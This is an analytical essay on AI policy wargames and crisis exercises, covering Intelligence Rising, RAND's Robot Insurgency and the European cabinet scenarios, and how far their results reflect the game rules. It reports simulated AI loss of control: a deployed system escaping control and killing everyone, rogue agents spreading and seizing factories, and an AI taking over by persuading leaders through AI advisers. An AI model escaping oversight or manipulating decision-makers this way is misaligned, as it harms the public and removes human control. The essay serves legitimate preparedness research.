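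The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, listing the main events at each stage and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage, military threats and competition for researchers. Facilitators completed the form for 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games.

A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who wasn't a facilitator, ran the rest of the process. Saeri gave the facilitators the forms from their own games to refresh their memories. Each facilitator then separately answered three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their views. The three put their answers on virtual sticky notes, worked together to sort them into groups, and agreed on a label for each group. The second question produced 12 groups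 of recurring patterns.

The results are therefore the pooled memories of three experienced facilitators, who also designed the game. Most of the frequencies are phrases such as "most games" or "a few games" rather than counts, and "most games" could mean 25 or 40. The facilitators wrote separate lists first, which gives some protection against a single dramatic game shaping the findings, because only one of them may have seen it.

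### How the race starts and who joins it

When companies publish all their research, a race between them "almost always" develops. Each company can see how close its rivals are, and early leads tend to grow, so holding back for even one turn puts a company at a serious disadvantage. Players put a lot of effort into building their research capacity. Tencent's players, for example, have run recruitment drives through the company's popular video games.

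Governments soon get involved. In most games they compete through companies, by funding them, buying their services or partnering with them. In "a large minority of games" governments compete directly, and they often have to nationalise companies to do so because the companies are better at research. If the American and Chinese governments mostly stay out, American companies tend to finish first, but this sometimes provokes a violent response from China.

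The four teams usually end up as two national blocs. The Chinese government and the Chinese company effectively become one actor. Their players spend most of their turns planning together, although the facilitator introduces them as separate teams and nobody tells them to cooperate. The American government spends its early turns trying to persuade American companies to work with it. The companies often want something in return, such as favourable regulation, and in "quite a few games" they agree to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources. They also act behind their government's back much more often than Chinese companies do.

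American attempts at nationalisation usually come late and often end in a public-private partnership. The company often keeps the final decision about deploying radically transformative AI, while the government provides military protection. American players very rarely invoke the Defense Production Act, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues think could effectively let the government take control of a company. They suspect that by this stage the companies are too rich and influential for the government to try. The Chinese government often has an advantage because it can nationalise companies more easily. But the facilitators set how hard nationalisation is, so this pattern is weaker evidence than the seating arrangements, which the players chose themselves.

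Players frequently reject the possibility that a single company could become rich enough to determine the future on its own. Gruetzemacher and colleagues aren't sure whether this shows good judgement about markets or a lack of imagination. They point out that the East India Company was once extraordinarily dominant.

### Theft and close finishes

Theft of AI secrets was one of the most common events in all the games. Players stole algorithms or model weights, the numbers that store what an AI has learned. With a copy of the weights and enough computers, a thief can run the model without training it.

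Early in the game, teams use their cyber power to spy on each other and sabotage research. Governments also use traditional methods, such as bribing a rival's employees. AI research then makes hacking more powerful, for example by automating the search for software flaws, so attackers are strongest late in the game, when there is most to steal. Surprisingly often, one bloc leads in AI by then and the other in cyber power, and the bloc that is behind in AI can catch up by stealing. Companies and governments on the leading side sometimes pool their defences, but attackers can still get in with a lucky roll.

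Theft makes a lead hard to keep, and often more than one team develops radically transformative AI on the final turn. A published breakthrough can have the same effect, because several companies can build on it at once. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this "winners take all rather than winner takes all". However, each turn represents two years, so two companies that finish 18 months apart can count as tied, although in reality 18 months might be a decisive lead. The rules therefore probably exaggerate how often a race would end in a tie.

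Most teams secretly use underhanded tactics that they publicly condemn. Players who neglected security are often shocked to discover near the end of the game that a rival has copied their work. Sometimes they negotiate, sometimes the discovery leads to an attack, and sometimes nobody reacts and both blocs deploy their systems. The facilitators now see theft as one of the most likely triggers of a conventional or nuclear war late in an AI race.

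They also noticed that building up military force can be less destabilising than building up cyber power, possibly because rivals can see an army and respond in time, whereas a team can develop its hacking abilities in secret. Players also seem to think that hacking breaks fewer international norms than using military force.

### When the runner-up attacks

In "quite a few games", the second-place bloc attacks the leader to stop it from finishing. For example, China and Tencent might learn that Alphabet is close to radically transformative AI and launch a joint cyberattack on its project.

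The attackers often know this is dangerous, but they think losing the race would be worse. Suppose a government values its current position at 100 and expects to keep only 10 if its rival deploys first. An attack has a 30% chance of preserving its position and a 70% chance of leaving it with nothing. Attacking is worth 30 on average, which is more than 10, so the government attacks even though it will probably lose everything. If a treaty guaranteed that it would keep 60 after losing the race, attacking would no longer make sense. These numbers are invented, but the facilitators use the same reasoning to explain why runners-up attack and why a guarantee might stop them.

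Some attacks involve troops or autonomous weapons, and "a few games" include the use of nuclear weapons. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, military conflict never improves the outcome of a game. Conflict destroys data centres and safety research, reduces the supply of researchers, and gives everyone a reason to deploy quickly before the next attack.

Computing power becomes highly contentious in "most games". In "around a third of the most recent games", it is the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, and Chinese forces seize the factories of the chipmaker TSMC. This sets Western companies back significantly, and it can help China if the factories start working again. But Taiwan doesn't usually decide the game, since disruption to the chip supply tends to slow AI progress without stopping it. This may be because companies still have the chips they bought earlier.

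In August 2025, TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* described a game in Paris that took a similar course. The 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator, Gruetzemacher, announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. This is plausible, because a China that can't buy advanced chips has less to lose if an invasion shuts down the factories that make them. The players carried on racing. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a system without being sure it was safe, and it escaped human control and killed everyone.

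### Why governments and treaties rarely slow the race

In most games, AI companies move faster than governments can plan. Government players spend their turns dealing with the consequences of products companies have already released. Some are still working on misinformation and data governance when companies are close to automating a large share of jobs. Government players also struggle to think of inventive policies.

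The designers partly built this in, since they wanted companies to race ahead unless governments acted early, so it isn't surprising that governments fall behind in the first few turns. The more informative result is that governments usually don't change their approach after seeing the same cycle several times. A government team can spend an action preparing for the next technology, but existing problems are more visible, and each turn allows only two policy actions.

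In some games, a government acts firmly on AI safety early on and then turns to other goals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues worry that the interest governments have shown since ChatGPT's release in 2022 could fade in the same way, and that it might take an accident to revive it. Voters are also slow to react. AI becomes the deciding issue in an American presidential election in only "a small number of games", and then only near the end.

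American elections also make the country a less reliable partner. As an election approaches, the American team may use all its actions to keep its party in power. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president is usually very disruptive, because the players tend to abandon their predecessor's agreements and other countries stop trusting them. Gruetzemacher told Axios in March 2025, two months into Donald Trump's second term, that races are very sensitive to changes of power in the US, "and that's exactly what we're seeing right now". This supports the game only slightly, because all the players in the study had already lived through most or all of Trump's first term and may have been remembering it when they decided how a new Republican president would behave.

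Treaties don't work much better. Only "a few games" produce an agreement to slow down or to develop radically transformative AI jointly, and usually at least one party with significant research resources cheats. This makes sense, because such a party might be able to finish the technology alone, whereas a team with little research capacity can't win by cheating.

When players portray Chinese and American leaders more realistically, the race often leads to negotiations just before the end. By then both sides are short of time and usually can't find an arrangement that satisfies them. If they do sign a hurried agreement, someone often breaks it, and the game ends in a cyber or military conflict.

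### What came before the good endings

Good outcomes almost always required coordination between teams that had strong reasons to compete. Players had the best chance when they recognised the scale of the problem early, built trust over several years and then agreed on rigorously verified treaties that bound companies as well as governments. The order matters because inspections take time to set up.

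Games also frequently ended better when teams paused before anyone reached either of the two final technologies. A pause gives teams time to complete the safety technologies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that such caution is perhaps less realistic than the rest of the game.

One country's safety research can also benefit other countries. The facilitators think an agreement to share the work is worthwhile even though some teams will contribute much more than others and some may take advantage of it. In almost every game, at least one team champions AI safety, although some may do so cynically to gain soft power. Having a champion helps but doesn't guarantee a good ending, because the other teams can keep racing.

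The facilitators came to think that guarantees of autonomy are often necessary, with China and the US each promising that if it finished first, the other could keep its own government and values. This removes the runner-up's main reason to attack, but the promise is hard to make credible. If China developed radically transformative AI first, it might be powerful enough to break any promise without being punished. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest building the commitment into the AI systems themselves and having each side verify that the other has done so. Rival governments would then have to open their most sensitive national security projects to each other, which the researchers consider unprecedented.

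The two sides would also have to agree on what autonomy means, including whether China would let Western countries build their own radically transformative AI. If it didn't, those countries might have to use Chinese systems that follow Chinese rules on censorship and government oversight. Existing disputes make an agreement even harder, because China claims Taiwan and Russia is trying to annex territory from other states. A guarantee of the status quo would require both to give up territory they want.

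### How the facilitators changed their minds

Running the game made the three facilitators much more worried about a race, and especially about a direct war over AI. They had seen how easily the runner-up could come to feel justified in attacking. War would be a danger in addition to misaligned AI, and the threat of war could also make misalignment more likely, since a government that expects an attack has less time for safety work.

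The three facilitators also became more willing to accept China finishing first, although all are researchers who live in Britain or the US and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values. Players in the role of the Chinese government tended to prioritize alignment, and in the games China won, the teams had often reduced safety risks as much as possible. The facilitators concluded that Western countries losing the race but keeping their autonomy and values would be far better than a global catastrophe.

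Unlike the comparison between losing a race and losing everything, the claim that a victorious China would probably have taken more care over safety depends on the games, and the evidence for it is weak. Most players came from Europe or the US, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that American players had trouble switching between playing Democratic and Republican presidents, so there is little reason to think they can portray the Chinese leadership accurately.

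The facilitators also no longer think that informing or lobbying governments and companies is enough to influence them. In the games, players often understood the risks but still responded to the incentives of their roles, so the facilitators now think changing those incentives is crucial. They recommend, for example, that the US act early to prepare legal options for nationalising AI companies, with safeguards, so that it doesn't have to improvise them in a crisis.

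The games also made the facilitators more aware of luck. They compare the dice to Cold War incidents in which decisions by individual Soviet officers, such as Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, probably prevented a nuclear war. They have swung between optimism and pessimism, and some are more pessimistic than others. Their optimism comes from "a handful of games" in which players managed to coordinate. All three expect the world to be dramatically different in 10 or 20 years.

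### From the game to the world

The games resemble reality most closely in their incentives. A real company that falls behind can lose researchers and investors to its rivals, and a real government may fear what another country would do with radically transformative AI. Players can feel some of the same pressure even if they don't share a real leader's personality.

A much simpler experiment supports part of this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired strangers to play rival companies for at least five rounds and ten on average. Players could develop their technology safely or unsafely, and whoever had taken the most development steps by the end won. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. They played anonymously and got their information from a screen, so no facilitator was there to steer them towards a particular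 story. The experiment suggests that competition alone can make people take more risks, but it can't show whether governments would launch cyberattacks or break treaties.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that very few companies, and the governments that regulate them, have most of the influence over advanced AI. The best researchers like to work with each other, and training a leading model takes enormous computing power, so the companies that are already ahead find it easier to stay there. If this is right, adding more teams to the games might not change the results much. The small number of players would be a serious objection if power over AI were spread widely among the world's countries and companies.

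The players also knew more about AI than the general public. At least 39 of the 43 games included at least a couple of people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. People already working in these fields were the majority in at least 10 games, and people training to do so were in another 15. Such players are more likely to try actions that a real company or government would consider, but they don't necessarily know how a president or chief executive would choose between those actions.

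Avin and colleagues add that role-play can reveal when different strategies lead to the same result, which may then not depend much on what any one actor does. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that US officials also played out a race between the US and China in classified meetings in the White House Situation Room. The meetings began in 2022 and included officials from the defence, state, energy and commerce departments. They show that senior officials took the method seriously, but Sullivan wouldn't reveal how the exercises ended, so they can't confirm the results of other games.

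Repetition strengthens the case up to a point. An attack by a runner-up in a single game might be due to one aggressive player, but that explanation is much less likely if runners-up attack in many games with different players. However, every game in the study used the same core rules, and playing more games can't show whether those rules match the world. Suppose the game has an 80% chance of regularly producing attacks if real races do, and a 40% chance if they don't. Finding that it regularly produces attacks would then double the odds that real races do too. Once 43 games have made that pattern clear, another game would barely change those odds.

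A game with different rules and designers would add more evidence, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they would like other teams to develop such games for comparison. RAND's exercises provide a partial comparison. In six runs of a scenario that Predd, Chessen and Smith describe, players advising the US president learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then claimed to have built AGI and asked for government support. Players who thought AGI would give whoever got it first a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. So the pressure to race appeared in RAND's exercise too, but how strongly players felt it depended on what they believed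 about the technology.

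## The case for the exercises as preparation and teaching

People who value AI exercises as preparation think they can be useful even if a real AI race goes quite differently. An exercise can show officials that they lack a plan, give them practice at deciding together, or make an unfamiliar future concrete enough to think about. Similarly, a hospital fire drill may reveal a locked exit, which is worth knowing about even if the hospital never catches fire.

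Specialists often claim only that wargames are useful for preparation and teaching. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, says wargames can't predict what will happen in a crisis but can explain how and why players reached an outcome. *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, published by War on the Rocks, offers decision-makers the rule of thumb that if they want a number, they should probably use another method. By that rule, a government could use an exercise to find out whether anybody has the authority to switch off a data centre, but shouldn't use one to estimate the chance of an AI takeover.

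### What policy games are for

Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, divides games that inform policy into four kinds, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. In a system exploration game, experts reveal how they think a problem works and how it might develop. An alternative conditions game puts players in different circumstances to see how their decisions change. In an innovation game, players look for options that break with current policy. An evaluation game judges players' actions against a standard, for example whether they warned their allies as quickly as a treaty requires.

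Most AI exercises are closest to system exploration. The Plan A and Optimal China games are a small example of alternative conditions, since the organisers changed which government was worried about AI. Evaluation is hard to apply to misaligned AI because someone has to decide the right response beforehand, and experts disagree about what it is.

Teaching, the main purpose of Intelligence Rising, falls outside these four kinds. Players learn by making decisions and seeing the results. Armed forces have long taught officers this way, and Bartels regards the benefits for military education as well documented. But military instructors can draw on centuries of real wars, while people who teach with an AI exercise have no past cases to check their lessons against, because nobody has lived through a race to superintelligence.

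Edward Parson, whose test for role-play Avin and colleagues borrowed, considered four possible uses of games in a 1996 book chapter. According to the blog post *Parson* (2007), these were running experiments, instructing decision-makers, prompting creative ideas and combining different people's knowledge. Parson found games unsuitable for most experiments because they are hard to repeat under controlled conditions. This is a reason not to treat 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising as 43 trials of the same experiment, but it doesn't count against the other three uses. Combining knowledge may be especially valuable for AI, because engineers who know how a model could copy itself seldom work in the same office as lawyers who know what a president can order a company to do.

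### RAND's "Day After" format

Smith and colleagues cite Parson's chapter for the idea that games help when people don't yet know which factors in a problem matter or how they interact. They also expect the US government to develop its AGI policy mostly by reacting to crises, because AGI's effects could be huge but are too uncertain for officials to address them all in advance. Officials can still prepare contingency plans, and a simulated crisis is an inexpensive way to find out which plans they need.

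A "Day After" exercise lasts two hours. Usually, 10 to 16 participants form a simulated Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials who advise the US president on security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and runs the meeting. Participants represent their assigned departments' interests but don't have to imitate the real officeholders. Nobody needs to prepare, which makes it easier to recruit busy officials and to repeat the exercise with different groups. RAND has used the format for several scenarios, including the race with China that Predd and colleagues describe.

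In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee on intelligence reports and public news about an unfolding crisis. Participants ask questions, discuss options that their fictional staffs have drawn up, and recommend a response to the president. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process. They then look back at their first decision. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to see what could have prevented it.

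RAND's description of the format includes no dice and no way to win. The designers write the second turn in advance, so a committee faces the same disaster whatever it does. This limits what participants can learn, because they never see whether their plan would have worked. But facilitators don't have to invent the outcome, as they often do in Intelligence Rising.

The crisis is set only 12 to 18 months in the future. Unless the scenario specifies a change, participants can assume that today's politics, alliances and technical weaknesses still exist. A Treasury official can therefore explain what the Treasury could do.

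Notetakers record what participants want to know and what they wish they had, including needs that the discussion only implies. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs, looking for questions that decisions depended on, capabilities the government might develop, and "playbooks", or plans that officials could write before a crisis. The resulting lists are partly the analysts' own work, because inferring unstated needs takes judgement.

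### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The scenario opens with a massive cyberattack on American self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, similar attacks are happening around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible.

All four groups discussed who the attacker might be, because the response they wanted depended on the answer.

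| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured | China's part in the response |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and mobilise to prevent further Chinese moves, such as one against Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the AI from spreading | Essential partner |

A committee that isn't sure who is behind an attack can't safely combine the responses to each possibility. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that China is responsible and a 40% chance that a rogue AI is. Moving warships towards Taiwan would make Chinese officials less willing to help contain an AI, while giving China details of American networks would be reckless if China were the attacker. Waiting for better evidence is risky too, because an AI that copies itself gets harder to contain.

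Participants therefore looked for "no-regret" measures that made sense whoever was to blame. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Participants also wanted the government to trace AI attacks much faster. They favoured more aggressive action because they were unsure whether more attacks were coming.

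In the second turn, a week later, investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories. Nobody knows their goals, and they don't communicate. All four groups wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. All four also thought they would need China's help, and that a private channel for this, set up before the crisis, would be useful.

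The groups repeatedly identified things they thought the government couldn't do. They wanted to switch off only the most dangerous machines, but they didn't know which machines were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They also didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They wanted people who could quickly examine an AI model, trace its origin and judge whether the attack was an accident. Many participants pointed out that most people with these skills work in the private sector, so the government might need to partner with AI companies. All four groups also wanted backups for essential systems such as finance, food and health care.

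Two groups discussed what to tell the public, but neither reached agreement. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy machines that could become dangerous. Others replied that people would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

The best argument for the exercises as preparation is that they expose gaps like these. An official doesn't have to trust the game's rules or players to check whether a government has a list of systems to disconnect. The scenario was set in late 2025 and early 2026, and no such attack happened then. That would count against the scenario as a forecast, but a government that had no backup systems in the exercise still has to decide whether to build them.

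However, the participants may not always have known what the government could do. RAND's figures add up to 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and 33 of them analysts from RAND or elsewhere. In one run, nine of the 12 were junior analysts, and only the last run consisted entirely of current and former officials. An analyst who says that the government has no plan for shutting down infected robots may not know about a secret one, so the same statement from a former deputy secretary is much better evidence.

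Peter Huang, a participant in the Institute for Security and Technology's loss-of-control exercise that April, also remarked that there was no plan or manual for reacting to any of the events in the simulation, and doubted that anybody could write one that covered every possible threat. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that researchers have worked extensively on alignment and prevention but very little on what to do once an AI is operating outside human control. The paper proposes a framework that sorts incidents into three severity classes and covers containing the AI, neutralising the threat and making infrastructure more resilient.

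RAND is considering further runs in which participants already have some of the capabilities that earlier groups lacked, such as a quick way to trace the attack. In Bartels's terms, these runs would test alternative conditions rather than explore a system. They could also show whether the earlier groups had asked for the right capabilities. If groups that learned the attacker's identity within an hour still couldn't agree on a response, faster tracing would be less valuable than the first four groups believed.

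### The European exercises

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila jointly developed exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials per session played members of a national cabinet. The sessions took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France, and Shamir and colleagues published the findings in July 2026. In the scenario, criminals are using an AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. Its fictional developer has received government money and support. If the cabinet acts against the developer, it has to admit that its own oversight failed and turn on a company it has treated as a national asset.

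The cabinet also has no reliable way to find out how dangerous FlowGPT is. It depends on a risk assessment that the developer provides voluntarily, and the developer has an obvious reason to play down the risks. Misalignment would create the same problem, because a government that can't check a company's claims about what criminals can do with a model probably can't check claims about the model's goals either.

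In the second turn, a competitor releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It is as capable as FlowGPT and has few safeguards. Any influence the cabinet had over FlowGPT's developer is now of little use, because criminals can switch to the new model and nobody can recall downloaded copies.

Participants spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis when they could have been responding. They wanted governments to agree in advance on thresholds for what counts as one. They also found that national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their systems were, so they couldn't decide which to protect first. One proposal was to use public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information from developers. This is easier to arrange before a crisis than during one, when the government needs the developers' help.

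The European and American groups both worried about how much governments depend on AI companies for technical knowledge. Their agreement makes the concern more credible because they were in different countries and worked through different scenarios, although RAND helped design both sets of exercises and used the same format.

### What AI companies practise

AI companies prepare for similar disasters, but with different aims. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes their exercises more fully than Wilkins did. Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through what might happen after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely one is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. A swarm of rogue agents might escape from a company's internal tests, or a criminal might find a new use for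 an existing model. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months.

RAND's participants hoped to draw on AI companies' expertise in such a crisis, but the planning Curi describes is mostly political. Executives expect public anger and demands for strict laws, and they are hurrying to educate members of Congress so they can shape the legislation that follows. This might lead to better laws, but it also prepares the companies to protect themselves, and a company could do it well without getting any better at stopping a rogue AI.

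The companies may also run technical drills that nobody described to Curi. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's teams work through a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

### Whether exercises change what people think or do

Governments want these exercises. Canada's Privy Council Office, for example, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. But demand isn't evidence that participants learn anything. To measure whether they do, researchers would have to test them before and after an exercise, and preferably also test similar people who didn't take part.

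Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention evaluations of Intelligence Rising's players and name a forthcoming paper by Mani and others that is expected to discuss them. The facilitators believe the game has been effective in exposing players to the complexity and uncertainty of AI governance, but this belief is based on their impressions rather than on measurement.

The facilitators also noticed that, over the years, new groups arrived knowing more about AI risk and were better at portraying different actors. They had this knowledge before they played, and public discussion of AI grew enormously after ChatGPT's release, so the game shouldn't be credited with the improvement.

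Some people say that an exercise changed their views. Adler makes this claim in the title of an essay, and Mowshowitz came away from the Berkeley game with firmer views. These accounts don't show how common such changes are.

The facilitators' experience suggests a limit to how real a game can make the future feel. They had simulated rapid AI progress for years, but they were still emotionally unprepared when it arrived in an actual product with little warning. They could, however, reason about it and redirect their work. Playing the game for one afternoon probably won't remove the shock either, but it might help people think more clearly afterwards.

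Girven, who works on RAND's exercises, calls preparedness a discipline that people must practise before the future arrives. However, RAND used different participants in each run of Robot Insurgency, so each person got about two hours of practice from it. That may be long enough to discover that a plan is missing, but it is very little time to build a skill compared with the simulator training that airline pilots repeat throughout their careers.

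Changes in policy would be stronger evidence than changes in opinion. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes a possible case. The US Army held an exercise about a war in the Pacific with cybersecurity executives from 14 technology companies. Afterwards it began considering a policy that would give AI agents more autonomy in some situations, especially in wartime. The timing suggests the exercise had some influence, but the Army may already have been moving towards such a policy. Some organisers hope exercises will make officials more cautious about AI, but this one seems to have made officials more willing to let AI act alone.

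### Persuading without informing

A vivid exercise can change people's beliefs without giving them better reasons for those beliefs. An official who has spent an afternoon dealing with 26 deaths and a global takeover of factories may leave thinking that such an attack is likely, even though it happened only because the designers scripted it. Some organisers want to change people's beliefs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list raising awareness of catastrophic and existential risks as one of Intelligence Rising's two purposes, and RAND promotes games partly because they teach in a "visceral manner". RAND funded its Robot Insurgency exercises partly with gifts from donors who have long supported work on AI risk, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. It says donors have no influence over its findings.

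A later RAND exercise shows how much participants' priorities depend on the disaster simulated. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. These participants gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning, whereas the Robot Insurgency groups had asked for ways to shut down machines and restore infrastructure. Both answers are sensible for the crisis each group faced, but a government can't use them to decide how to divide its budget between the two threats. An official who attends only one exercise could easily overrate the danger it covered.

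An exercise can also teach a bad habit. In Robot Insurgency, participants find out after a week that AI agents were responsible. In a real crisis, the evidence might stay ambiguous for months, and officials who had practised with this scenario might wait for confirmation that never comes.

Defenders can reply that people tend to neglect risks they know only from reports, so a vivid experience may correct a mistake instead of creating one. They can also point out that participants learn from each other. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that nobody, however imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. In one of the four Robot Insurgency groups, participants realised that the AI had probably compromised the communication networks the government would need for its response. An official who heard this learned about a specific weakness, even if the rest of the scenario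 was far-fetched.

The follow-up to an exercise therefore matters a great deal. War on the Rocks advises game designers to plan follow-up research before the game, and to combine games with modelling and other methods. For example, if participants say that hospitals need backup systems, engineers can check how long hospitals could run without their networks. Researchers have to look outside the game for evidence to test participants' belief that a rogue AI attack is likely, because the exercise provides none.

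A fair test would also compare the exercise with a cheaper way of teaching the same material. Lux Capital's *Why immersion and not realism is critical for wargaming* interviews an academic at King's who studies how to tell whether wargames work. For an AI exercise, researchers could randomly assign half of a group of officials to play and give the other half a two-hour briefing with the same facts. Three months later, both halves would write a response plan for a new AI crisis, and judges would score the plans without knowing who had played. If the players were more worried than the other officials but their plans were no better, the exercise would have persuaded them without preparing them any better than the briefing did.

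## The case that the results come from the rules and the players

A game is evidence about AI races only if it could have turned out differently, and sceptics doubt that many of these games could have. The designers decide what counts as winning, the facilitator decides which actions succeed, and many of the players were already worried about AI races. When Axios reported that six years of Intelligence Rising had validated alarm about runaway competition, it treated the results as independent of these influences. But if the rules and the choice of players make a race almost certain, observing 43 races provides hardly more evidence than observing one.

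### An old argument about wargames

*Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) recounts a 1964 argument about crisis games between Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones, in drafts they circulated through RAND's internal mail. Levine worried that a scenario people had acted out would start to seem more likely than the ones they hadn't. He also worried that the players, as "ersatz people" in an "ersatz history", might behave quite unlike the real leaders. Worst of all, he thought, people might use the results as evidence when they had no value as evidence.

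RAND's games from the 1950s had already given some grounds for thinking that results come from the rules and the players. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) compares rival games about the Cold War built by RAND's mathematicians and its social scientists. The mathematicians' game was highly abstract, and its players were quick to use nuclear weapons. In one session, the United States and the Soviet Union dropped hydrogen bombs as early moves, and a third player, representing an invented Middle East, then occupied them both. The social scientists' game was more realistic and left players freer, and they never used nuclear weapons. Some of them had called for bold policies in print but became very cautious once they had to make the decisions.

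Someone who had watched only the mathematicians' game might have concluded that the superpowers would rush into nuclear war. The two games had different players as well as different rules, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. The social scientists also complained that the mathematicians' game still relied on judgement, which was hidden in the definitions of its variables. The same complaint applies to Intelligence Rising. A fall in global stability from 7 to 3 depends on somebody's decisions about how much each problem would lower the score, even though it looks like a measurement.

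Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, calls wargame adjudicators "dominant players" because they control what everybody else's moves achieve, although people who run wargames tend to think of them as impartial. Their influence makes results especially unreliable for new problems, where there is little experience or data to guide a ruling. A race to superintelligence is one such problem, since adjudicators have no earlier cases to consult, as they do for tank battles.

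### From rule to finding

Gruetzemacher and colleagues supply much of the sceptics' material themselves. Their list of recurring patterns has a column for the game rule or component relevant to each one. They list the option to act in secret as relevant to deception, and the victory conditions as relevant to attacks by the runner-up. The column is blank for only three patterns. In several cases the connection is close, though a relevant rule isn't necessarily the cause of a pattern.

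The rules encourage deception because they let teams act in secret and reward them for getting ahead, but not for keeping a treaty. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede in a footnote that the game is "implicitly zero sum", and they write that duplicity is to be expected in such a game. Players who know the rules can exploit this. In one game, an experienced player played China and put large resources into secret moves from the start. Despite two rounds of bad dice rolls, China built a strong advantage in cyber power. A reader could easily mistake the player's knowledge of the rules for an insight into how Beijing behaves.

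Governments fall behind partly because the rules give them too few actions. Suppose that companies launch three products a turn, each with one harmful side effect, and that a government needs one action to deal with each. If both governments use one action on side effects and one on national advantage, one problem is left over every turn. If each leftover problem lowers stability by one point, stability falls from 7 to 3 in four turns. These numbers are invented, but the facilitators report that stability commonly drops to 2 or 3 by then. The governments could keep up by using three of their four combined actions on side effects, but that would leave only one for everything else, such as treaties or elections.

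The game's pace of technological progress also affects the results. Avin and colleagues listed the sped-up timeline as a limitation in 2020 and said they stressed it in every debrief. In a ten-year game, a government gets about five turns and ten policy actions. If the same technology took 20 years, the government would get 20 actions, and a treaty that needs years of trust-building would be much easier to finish. This objection is somewhat weaker now, because the sped-up timeline turned out to be more accurate than the designers' own forecasts.

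Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that disruptions to the chip supply slow AI progress without stopping it. The games were based on the assumption that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC would be producing chips in Arizona by 2026 or 2027. By the time they wrote the paper, Gruetzemacher and colleagues expected this in 2028, and they warned that losing Taiwan could be worse than in the games.

Facilitators make it easier for Chinese teams to nationalise companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this is a large part of why China had more success coordinating safe development at home. That success seems to have helped the facilitators accept the idea of China finishing first. Their reason to worry less about a Chinese victory therefore came partly from a belief about Chinese politics that was already in the rules.

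In the exercises, China acts more responsibly and predictably than the United States, which is one of the three patterns with no corresponding rule. The rules do include American elections, which probably make China look steadier by comparison. The rest may come from how the players imagined China, since they were mostly Europeans and Americans who felt less comfortable in Chinese roles. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that even players who seemed confident in a role weren't necessarily portraying it accurately.

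In exercises like Adler's, dice and the *AI 2027* scenario fix the AI's values and the pace of its progress, but the facilitator decides what its abilities can achieve. The player who compared Plan A with Optimal China concluded that an AI can take over by persuasion before it is superhumanly persuasive, because by then everybody important has an AI adviser. But this player wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the exercises. Such a takeover fails if the facilitator rules that a president ignores the adviser.

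### The arithmetic of the safety roll

Suppose *n* teams deploy on the final turn, and each team's system has a chance *p* of being safe. Because the rules require every system to pass its own safety roll, the chance of a good ending is *p*^*n*.

The published paper doesn't give the real odds, so this example assumes each system has a 70% chance of being safe (*p* = 0.7). The chance of a good ending is then 70% if one team deploys, 49% if two do and about 34% if three do. For the chance to stay at 70% with three teams deploying, each system would need an 89% chance of being safe.

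Players who use this rule will learn that it is dangerous for several teams to finish together, and that agreements to prevent this are valuable. But this lesson assumes, first, that the systems succeed or fail independently. Theft is among the most common events in the game, so the systems that teams deploy on the final turn may be copies of one design with the same flaws. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 70% however many teams deploy. The lesson also assumes that one unsafe system is enough to ruin the world. If a safe system could protect everybody from the unsafe ones, extra teams would help.

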